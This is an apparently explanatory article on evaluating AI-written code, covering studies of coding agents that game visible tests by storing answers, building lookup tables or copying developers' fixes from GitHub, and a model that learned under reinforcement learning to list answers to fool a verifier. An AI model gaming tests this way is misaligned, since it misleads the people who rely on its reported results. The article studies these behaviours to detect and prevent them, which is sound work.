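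Across the three agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. After reading them, the researchers classified seven as gaming the tests, for example by storing the answers, and three as heuristics that worked for many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Three more heuristic programs, all by Claude Code, passed the held-out tests too, because the problem's tests covered the possible inputs poorly.

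Some programs stored answers so incompletely that they failed even the visible tests, so a researcher who examines only programs that pass those tests will miss these attempts.

Gabor and colleagues found that the best model judges detected gaming more reliably than the held-out tests did, and that adding those tests did little to improve detection. On problems with fair tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming. On the other problems, it missed two cases, both involving a problem with an incorrect test.

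This is good evidence that reading the code helps, but it doesn't show how accurate the judges are. Only 12 of the 308 programs in the comparison were confirmed cases. The researchers mainly read programs that some method had flagged, so they could have overlooked cases that every method missed. They also cite another study in which model judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, where the programs are much larger.

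The two methods also detect different problems. Held-out tests can show that a program is wrong, and they correctly rejected the four honest failures. A judge looks for signs that the agent avoided the problem, such as a table of test inputs or code that opens the test file. Reading the code would expose both Codex's lookup table and the function that always returns `False`, even if that function happened to be correct on 50 inputs. A tester can run the held-out tests first, because they cost less and hidden instructions in the code can't affect their results, and then have a model or a person read the programs that pass.

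Unfair tests may also lead agents to game them. For nine of the problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or used inputs that broke the problem's rules. The agents stored answers in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the others. An agent that has solved such a problem correctly may still fail the tests unless it stores the expected answers.

### Renaming as a check for stored answers

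The tester can also catch a stored answer by renaming the letters in an input she already has. If she replaces every a in `"aabc"` with q, every b with r and every c with s, she gets `"qqrs"`. The longest run must stay the same length, but `stored` returns 0 because the new string isn't in its table. This is the renaming relation used earlier for shortest paths. It doesn't catch `fitted`, which counts characters whatever they are.

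*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model must write a short rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A checking program, or verifier, then runs the rule on the same trains.

Some models listed the answers (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on) instead of writing a general rule. Such a list passes the verifier but doesn't explain why any train goes east. GPT-5 once wrote the list in the form of a rule, under which a train goes east if it has one of several individually named cars. Helff and colleagues therefore ran each rule again after consistently renaming all the trains and cars. A general rule still works after the renaming because it relies on properties such as colour, which don't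 change, but a list of the old names fails.

The table gives the number of answers, out of 1,000 puzzles, that passed with the original names but failed with the new ones. The last column shows how often, on the hardest 250 puzzles, the model found a rule that passed both checks.

| Model | Answers that depended on names | Hardest puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
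| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

Helff and colleagues link the behaviour to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check accepts its answer. None of the models without this training listed answers, but neither did two Olmo-3 models that had it. The researchers could only presume which training OpenAI had used for its models.

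Stronger evidence came from training a 7-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the verifier. In the first run, the verifier used the original names, and after about 250 of 500 steps the model began to score higher with those names than with new ones. The gap eventually reached about 3.5 points on a scale that goes up to 10. In the second run, the verifier renamed everything before checking, and the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle, but the model learned to produce lists in the run where the verifier accepted them.

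### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

In the train puzzles, the same shortcut worked every time. Ordinary test sets are less predictable, accepting wrong programs for some tasks but not for others. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on such tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

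Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 MBPP tasks in two groups of five runs, with 400 steps per run. In one group, a program earned a reward if it passed MBPP's original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass the tests that EvalPlus had added, about 105 per task. Zhang then used the added tests to compare the groups on 292 other tasks.

The weak tests rewarded many programs that the additional tests rejected. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model to see where this might happen. On the 77 tasks that Zhang identified as leaky from this sample, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. A tester can therefore find most of the leaky tasks from a small sample before any training.

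Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that about 48% contained real errors. Most of the rest had failed for other reasons, such as a faulty additional test, an invalid input or a time limit.

Training on the weak tests did little measurable harm. The group trained on the stronger tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead on the other tasks. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. But the weak tests inflated the model's measured success during training by 8.4 points. In two other small models, falsely rewarded programs were also concentrated on leaky tasks.

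Zhang thinks the tests mostly rewarded mistakes that the model already made, without teaching it new ways to exploit the tests. The share of falsely rewarded programs stayed at about 15% throughout training. In 9 of 11 persistent cases, among programs that passed the weak tests, the untrained models produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models.

This need not conflict with the result for the train puzzles. A model that learns to list answers can do so on every puzzle, while a mistake that gets past the tests for one MBPP task usually doesn't help on another. Zhang's models were also small and trained for only 400 steps, so longer training or larger models might still lead to more harm.

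### Signs that a model recalled the solution

None of these checks can identify a correct program that the model reproduced from memory. A researcher can only do that by changing the task or looking for knowledge that the model shouldn't have.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, took the second approach. They gave models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model named a correct file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, while the best result on issues from projects outside SWE-bench was 53%.

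A model that knows a project well might guess the file without having seen the fix. But the other projects included NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are also famous and widely used, so general familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Liang and colleagues also removed the functions that the developers' fix had changed and asked models to write them again without a specification. On SWE-bench tasks, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the developers' version exactly, compared with up to 18% on other benchmarks. (A token is a word, symbol or part of a word.)

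These results show that models remember something about the benchmark, but not how much it helps them. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the benefit by disguising the tasks. It rewords the issue, renames the project's files, classes and functions, reorders the code, and rewrites the part near the fault without changing its behaviour. It keeps a rewritten version only if the project's tests give the same results as before. The agent therefore has to fix the same fault in unfamiliar code.

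| Model and tasks | Original code | Disguised code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 of those tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer issues | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |

The figure for Gemini comes from tasks that Chen and colleagues chose because models seemed to have memorised them best, so it probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. Renaming accounted for most of the decline. Rewording the issue alone never lowered a model's score by more than 2 points, so a researcher who changes only the issue's wording may miss most of what a model has memorised.

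Unfamiliar names could also make a task harder for an agent that remembers nothing. The issues in the last row of the table help test this because they are newer than the model, so it can't have trained on their fixes. The disguise didn't lower the agent's score on them. But the agent solved only 19 of the 110, and the same relative decline as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant four or five fewer solved issues, so few that chance could have hidden a real decline. The disguise also made the agent take more steps on these issues, though the increase was far smaller than on the older ones.

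Another approach is to exclude tasks that a model appears to have seen. When *BenchChecker* (2026) did this, the scores of the top ten submissions fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more languages. On SWE-bench Verified, the relative decline was more than 20% for tasks that would take a person one to four hours and less than 10% for shorter tasks. Removing tasks also changes the mix of easy and hard ones, so these figures are less direct evidence of memorisation than a comparison of the same tasks before and after a change.

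Writing new task descriptions for old code changes offers some protection against memorisation. The benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses changes that developers had already published, but experts wrote new descriptions of the tasks. In a check, the agents' solutions overlapped with the published code much less than copied solutions would. That rules out word-for-word recall of most solutions, but the agents could still have remembered the general idea of a fix. Newly written tasks with unpublished solutions give better evidence that agents are not relying on memory.

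### Keeping the tests unseen

The simplest precaution is to generate the test inputs after the program is final. The tester can write the generator and the input contract in advance, then choose the random seed once she has the program. The agent can't include a lookup table of answers to these inputs, because they don't exist when it writes the program. The tester should record the seed so that others can repeat the test.

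The tester should also keep the reference out of reach, both while the agent works and while its program runs. Codex could fill its table only because GCC was available. It could also have written a "compiler" that passes every program to GCC. Comparing it with GCC would then never reveal a disagreement, however many fresh inputs she used. She can rule this out by running the candidate on a machine without the reference.

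Published solutions raise the same problem when an agent has internet access. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one model solved 351 tasks by copying the developers' fixes from GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They now let the agent connect only to the model it runs on, and they removed the fixes from the project histories it can read. They also apply the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project before running the tests, so nothing else the agent changed on its machine can affect the result. These measures can't remove a fix the model learned in training.

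Repeated feedback gradually reveals the held-out tests. The function that always returns `False` is wrong only on the few primes among the 50 numbers. If the tester reports which numbers it got wrong, the agent can add them as exceptions and pass all 50 next time. Drawing fresh inputs for each attempt helps, but the agent can still get lucky. With a 0.5% chance of passing each time, a hundred attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one pass. The tester should limit the number of attempts, report only whether the program passed, and keep a final set that she uses once.

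An earlier study by the SpecBench team suggests that repeated optimisation can widen the gap between improvement on a test and improvement on the real aim. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, guided by a simple speed test. The researchers also measured whether each change sped up the training of a complete model, which was the real aim. The share of tasks that improved on the simple test exceeded the share that improved on full training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100. These tests measured speed, so the figures don't carry over directly to tests of correctness.

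A published test set can still help developers find faults, but it can't serve as held-out evidence for models trained after its release. Replacing or repairing a benchmark built from real projects takes a lot of work. Dan and colleagues repaired or withdrew 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing problems that earlier audits had flagged.

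## Finding what input-output comparison misses

Fresh inputs can expose a program that has memorised its tests, but some faults are triggered only by inputs the tester didn't generate, and others never appear in the outputs she compares. Sometimes she can find these faults by choosing different inputs. Otherwise she has to observe something other than those outputs, or find a better oracle.

### Seven blind spots

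This function returns a person's initials:

```python
def initials(name):
    return "".join(word[0] for word in name.split(" "))
```

If the input contract requires a single space between words, the function can pass every valid test and still crash when a user types two spaces, because `split` produces an empty word between them. Testing more valid inputs won't expose the crash. The tester has to widen the contract to include whatever users can type, and decide how the program should handle it. Claude's C compiler had the same kind of gap with invalid programs.

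Other faults affect valid inputs that the generator never produces. In Java, programmers have often written the halving step of a binary search like this:

```java
int middle = (low + high) / 2;
```

In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum can pass Java's 32-bit limit of 2,147,483,647 and wrap round to a negative number, which gives a negative position. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a 2026 paper by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, points out that Java's own library contained this fault for nearly a decade. Testing a million more short lists would not have exposed it. As with the 32-bit number that has no positive counterpart, the tester has to aim for the limit or use a solver to find an input that reaches it.

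A function can also return the right answer and do damage elsewhere:

```python
def middle_item(items):
    items.sort()
    return items[len(items) // 2]
```

This returns the correct median for a list with an odd number of items, but it also sorts the caller's own list, and the rest of the program may depend on the original order. Almost any unsorted list will reveal the fault if the tester compares the arguments after the call as well as the results. Testing stored data may also require interrupting the program. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a database log that saves a record and then updates its index in a separate write. If the system crashes between the two writes, the index is wrong. Ordinary tests run to completion, so the tester has to stop the program between the writes and inspect what is left on the disk.

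The next function works correctly as long as only one call runs at a time:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if account.balance < amount:
        return False
    account.balance -= amount
    return True
```

Suppose two people each withdraw 80 from a shared balance of 100 at the same moment. If both calls check the balance before either subtracts from it, both withdrawals succeed. A good run and a bad run have the same inputs and differ only in the order of their steps. Two calls of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so the tester may repeat the test many times without triggering the fault. Abhishek Singh, a researcher who builds tools for concurrent programs, warns in The Hans India's *IIIT-H Prof’s Intelligent Bug Verification Tool Underscores The Software Design Phase* that random fuzzing may not trigger it either. The tester needs a tool that controls the order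 of the steps and can force a switch between the check and the subtraction.

Some timing faults appear only when many copies of a program run together. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* shows a model-written function that resends a failed web request after one second, and again after two. A single copy works well, but after an outage, thousands of copies wait the same lengths of time and can hit the recovering server in waves. A tester would need to simulate many clients to see the problem. Adding a random delay spreads the requests out.

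Slow programs can pass every comparison of outputs:

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    return any(items[i] in items[:i] for i in range(len(items)))
```

This function is correct for any list of whole numbers, but it compares each item with all the earlier ones. Without duplicates, a list of a thousand items takes about 500,000 comparisons, and a list of a million takes about 500 billion. The tester should time the program on lists of increasing length that contain no duplicates, because the function stops at the first duplicate it finds. If doubling the length roughly quadruples the time, the program will be too slow for large lists. She can measure memory in the same way.

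A security fault can be just as hard to see in ordinary outputs:

```python
def get_invoice(user, number):
    return invoices[number]
```

Customers who request their own invoices get the right ones, but the function never uses `user`, so anyone can get anyone else's invoice. The tester can expose this with one request from the wrong customer if the oracle requires the program to refuse it. Some other weaknesses can be found only by reading the program. For example, a password-reset code from Python's `random` module looks just like one from its `secrets` module, but an attacker who has seen enough earlier output from `random` can predict the next code.

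Faults of this kind may be far more common than crashes. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used an automated system to find 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8% were types that fuzzers usually find, such as memory errors. But the company has not named any of the projects, so outsiders can't check these figures.

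Finally, the reference may share the candidate's misunderstanding of the task:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

If both programs treat every year divisible by four as a leap year, they agree on every year, but both are wrong about 1900. Comparing them on more inputs won't expose the fault, and neither will a mathematical proof that they are equivalent. The tester needs information from another source, such as a published calendar. She could also use the fact that any 400 consecutive years in the modern calendar contain 97 leap years, whereas these programs would count 100.

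### Asking a solver for a difference

Where the reference is right and the difficulty is finding a rare input, a solver can cover far more inputs than a tester could run. In symbolic equivalence checking, a tool translates both programs into formulas. The tester then asks the solver whether any valid input makes them disagree:

$$\exists x:\quad x \in D \;\text{ and }\; C(x) \ne R(x)$$

If the solver finds such an input, the tester can run both programs on it to confirm the difference. If the solver proves that none exists, the programs are equivalent on *D*. The solver may also run out of time and give no answer.

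The binary-search fault makes a small example. Suppose a computer stores whole numbers from 0 to 15 and subtracts 16 from any sum above 15. The candidate calculates the middle as (*a* + *b*)/2, and the reference calculates it as *a* + (*b* − *a*)/2. Both drop any fraction, and the contract requires *a* ≤ *b*. The solver has to find values of *a* and *b* that give different results. There are two cases:

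- If *a* + *b* is at most 15, nothing wraps round. Both formulas give half of *a* + *b*, rounded down, so the programs agree.
- If *a* + *b* is 16 or more, the computer stores *a* + *b* − 16, so the candidate's result is 8 too low. For 7 and 9, the candidate returns 0 and the reference returns 8.

The solver would therefore return a pair such as 7 and 9. If the contract also limited both numbers to at most 7, their sum could not exceed 14 and the second case could never occur. The solver would then report that no difference exists, which would prove this for all 36 valid pairs. The same two cases cover Java's 32-bit numbers, which have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ valid pairs, far too many to try one by one.

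Loops are harder, because the length of the formula depends on how often the loop runs. Bounded equivalence checking copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times. Four copies are enough to compare `longest_run` with its reference on every string of up to four characters, in any alphabet. The solver could find the fault with the single letter `"a"`, for which the faulty version returns 0 instead of 1. But a program that went wrong only on strings of more than 100 characters would pass this check. A higher bound covers more inputs but makes the formula larger, and the solver may then fail to finish.

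The translation into formulas can also leave things out. If the tool treats whole numbers as unlimited, as in ordinary mathematics, it will report that the two ways of finding the middle are equivalent.

### Proofs that cover every length

To remove the bound, the tester needs a fact that stays true each time the loop runs. Suppose the repaired `longest_run` returns `max(best, current)`, and a model rewrites it to update `best` after every character:

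```python
def rewritten(s):
    best, current, previous = 0, 0, None
    for ch in s:
        current = current + 1 if ch == previous else 1
        best = max(best, current)
        previous = ch
    return best
```

Both versions always have the same value of `current`, which we can call *c*. Let *b* be the repaired version's `best` and *B* the rewritten version's. After every character, *B* equals the larger of *b* and *c*:

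1. At the start, all three are 0, so the statement is true.
2. If the next character repeats the previous one, *c* rises by 1. Both *B* and the larger of *b* and *c* become the larger of the old *b* and the new *c*.
3. If the next character is different, the repaired version sets *b* to the larger of *b* and *c*, which is the old *B*, and sets *c* to 1. The rewritten version sets *B* to the larger of the old *B* and 1, so the statement is still true.

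At the end, the repaired version returns the larger of *b* and *c*, and the rewritten version returns *B*. The two are therefore equivalent for strings of any length.

Translation validation applies this idea to compilers and other translators. The tool tries to prove that one particular output behaves like its source, rather than that the translator is always right. This suits language models, because nobody can prove that a model never makes a mistake. The tool has to work out which values in the two programs correspond, which is difficult if the model has reorganised the code. It may also fail to find a proof for a correct translation, so the tester can't treat a missing proof as evidence of a fault.

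A proof against a formal specification doesn't need a reference program. The tester states precisely what the output must satisfy. For `longest_run` on a non-empty string, the result must be the length of some substring that repeats a single character, and no such substring may be longer. A person or a model then writes a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq verifies every step, so the tester doesn't have to trust the proof's author.

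Writing such proofs has traditionally taken experts a long time. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, reports that proving that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees took four person-weeks of manual work in July 2025. The company estimates that newer AI agents could cut that to less than one person-week. The proof was about a model of the software, so it protects users only if the real code behaves like the model.

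Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project, in which Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem and had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

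The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reports in *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software") that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, the functions through which other software calls a library, would not fail under stated conditions. The proofs typically had about 600,000 lines each, and Rocq checked them all. During this work, Claude found faults that testing had missed for years. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

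The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs on a particular type of processor, in a simulated version of Linux. They also cover only the stated properties, so a decoder that turned every picture into a blank one could satisfy a specification that only rules out crashes.

### Should coding benchmarks require proofs?

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that benchmarks for AI-written code should include tasks in which the model must prove its program correct. They would keep tests, but they point out that each time researchers strengthen a benchmark, new models eventually reach the top score, and someone finds wrong programs that the stronger tests still accept. A proof covers every input in the specification. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs, because the checker only has to verify a proof it is given. But a program may be correct without anyone being able to find a proof.

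One experiment measured how often models could prove their own programs correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs in Lean for two benchmarks of short functions, Verina and VeriBench, with a formal specification for each task. A program had to compile within three retries and pass the task's tests. The same model then had 50 attempts to prove the program correct. If all of them failed, the model had another 50 attempts to prove that the program violated the specification on some valid input.

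| | Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |
| Programs that passed the tests | 142 | 136 | 60 | 44 |
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

The two models proved 20% and 26% of their test-passing programs correct on Verina, and only about 2% on VeriBench. This is good evidence that the models could write code much more easily than they could prove it correct. It gives little reason to think the tests were accepting wrong programs, because neither model proved any accepted program wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the unproved programs are probably correct, but argue that the user still has no verified reason to trust them.

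The low rates may also be out of date. Both models came out before March 2026, and the experiment limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which would rule out proofs nearly as long as those in Anthropic's project. Anthropic's 239 proofs show that a model can do much more with newer methods and a larger budget. But that count doesn't give a success rate, and proving that code doesn't crash is a different task from proving that it returns the right result.

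The paper also overstates some earlier findings about weak tests. It claims that HumanEval+ rejected roughly a third of the solutions that had passed the original HumanEval tests, but in Liu and colleagues' results the figure was under a quarter for every model with greedy decoding. It also says UTBoost showed that scores were 6 to 7 points too high, but UTBoost's corrections lowered the average score on SWE-bench Verified by less than one point. These errors make the gaps left by finite tests look larger than they are, though they don't undermine the argument that such gaps exist.

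Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote Lean specifications for six real bugs from SWE-bench. One was in a SymPy function that lists the derangements of a sequence, which are the rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each rearrangement with the sorted sequence instead of the original, so it accepted `[1, 0]` as a derangement of itself. SymPy's tests missed the bug, but the specification exposed it.

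A tester could also have exposed the bug by trying a few unsorted lists and checking that every item had moved, so the example shows a weakness in SymPy's tests rather than a limit of testing. The specification is also incomplete, because it requires every accepted rearrangement to be a derangement but doesn't require the function to accept any. A function that rejected everything would satisfy it, and a model could prove that in a few lines.

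Amrollahi and colleagues deliberately left the specification incomplete to target one known bug. In ordinary development, nobody knows in advance which requirement the program will break. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026), which shares an author with the Stanford paper, makes the related point that Lean can check a proof automatically, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement is what the user meant. Someone could write the mistaken leap-year rule into a specification as easily as into a reference program, and a proof would then confirm only that the program follows the mistaken rule.

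Most software has no formal specification, and writing one for an existing project can be difficult. The six specifications in the paper have a median length of only 28 lines, but the researchers selected them from about twenty attempts, and some of the others relied on assumptions that did not hold in the surrounding project. The researchers argue that benchmark authors need to write each specification only once, and everyone can then use it to evaluate new models. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a developer who wants to check one new feature has to do all the work herself.

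Commercial interest in the idea is growing. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Clark Barrett, another co-author, helped found a company that is building AI systems to verify software. Metz also warns that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

### Finding logic bugs by reading the code

When code has no specification, a person or a model can read it and try to infer the rules it should follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with such implicit rules. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect.

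*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers compared four ways to find bugs. They chose 21 known bugs from four projects, including the SQLite database and an image library. In each run, Claude Mythos 5 received the unpatched code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs. A bug counted as found if at least one input produced different results in the patched and unpatched versions. The grading was therefore a differential test with the patched version as the reference, but the model never saw the patch.

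The researchers ran each method three times per bug, first without telling the model which rule the code broke and then with the rule:

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 13, of which the symbolic engine confirmed 2 |

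The model found nearly all the bugs by code review or informal proof when it had the rule, but about half at best without it. Working out what the code should do was therefore a large part of the difficulty. No proof checker has verified the informal proofs, but they were still useful for finding bugs. The difference between 11 and 8 is too small to show that code review is the better method.

Fuzzing did badly even with the rule, so the lack of an oracle can't be the whole explanation. The fuzzer may have failed to reach the inputs on which the rule broke. Differential fuzzing can still be useful for checking a translation, because the tester has a trusted original to compare with, which the model in this experiment lacked.

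An input that produces different outputs from the two versions proves that they differ, but not that the model understood why. Anthropic's researchers assumed that the model did understand, but with up to 1,000 inputs per run, it might sometimes trigger a bug it had misunderstood.

The model may also have remembered some of the bugs. The researchers asked nine models about all 21 without showing them the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the 10 bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed later. No model recognised nine of the bugs, and these give a fairer comparison:

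| Model, using code review without the rule | All 21 bugs | The 9 that no model recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 |

Newer models still did better on the nine bugs, so memory probably doesn't explain all the improvement. But nine bugs are too few for a precise estimate.

The benchmark runs also found 316 other bugs in the old versions of the projects. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them. The other 127 need confirmation because a language model judged which findings were real. In a separate search, informal proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether certain small programs are safe to run. They also showed that the Rust compiler accepted a program that used memory after releasing it, which Rust's safety rules should prevent.

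Vagabond Research found a similar effect from telling a model what to look for. In more than 3,000 trials, five models wrote code for ten common types of production failure and then reviewed it. They caught the critical problem 13% of the time in an ordinary review, but every time when asked what could break in production. For the function that resends requests, asking what would happen with 1,000 clients was enough to reveal the problem. These results come from one author's newsletter, but they agree with Anthropic's. A tester who asks for a review should therefore write down the rules that matter, such as "no customer may see another's invoice", and ask how the code could break each one.

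### Choosing an added check

The easiest checks need only a small change to the existing test, such as comparing the arguments after each call or timing the program on longer inputs. Code review takes more work but can catch several kinds of fault that input-output comparison misses. Its findings can be wrong, so the reviewer should supply an input or a sequence of steps that demonstrates each fault. Formal proof makes most sense for short, critical code with a stable specification.

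Static analysis tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it, also take little computing time. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on 65,663 model-written programs from LiveCodeBench. They found very few security warnings but clear differences in how easy the code would be to maintain, which comparing outputs can't measure. The lack of warnings is weak evidence that other model-written software is secure, because contest programs seldom handle accounts or private data.

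| Blind spot | Would more inputs help? | Check to add |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the contract excludes | Only after the tester widens the contract | Invalid inputs, with a rule for how the program must respond |
| Rare conditions | Only if they target the condition | Values at the limits; a solver for short code |
| Side effects and stored state | Longer sequences of calls may help | Comparison of arguments, files and databases; a forced stop between writes |
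| Timing and concurrency | Rarely | A tool that controls the order of steps; a simulation of many clients |
| Running time and memory | Only larger or harder ones | Measurements at increasing sizes |
| Security | Only hostile ones, and not for every weakness | Written rules about who may do what; code review against those rules |
| A misunderstanding shared with the reference | No | Answers from an independent source; review of the specification by someone who knows the subject |
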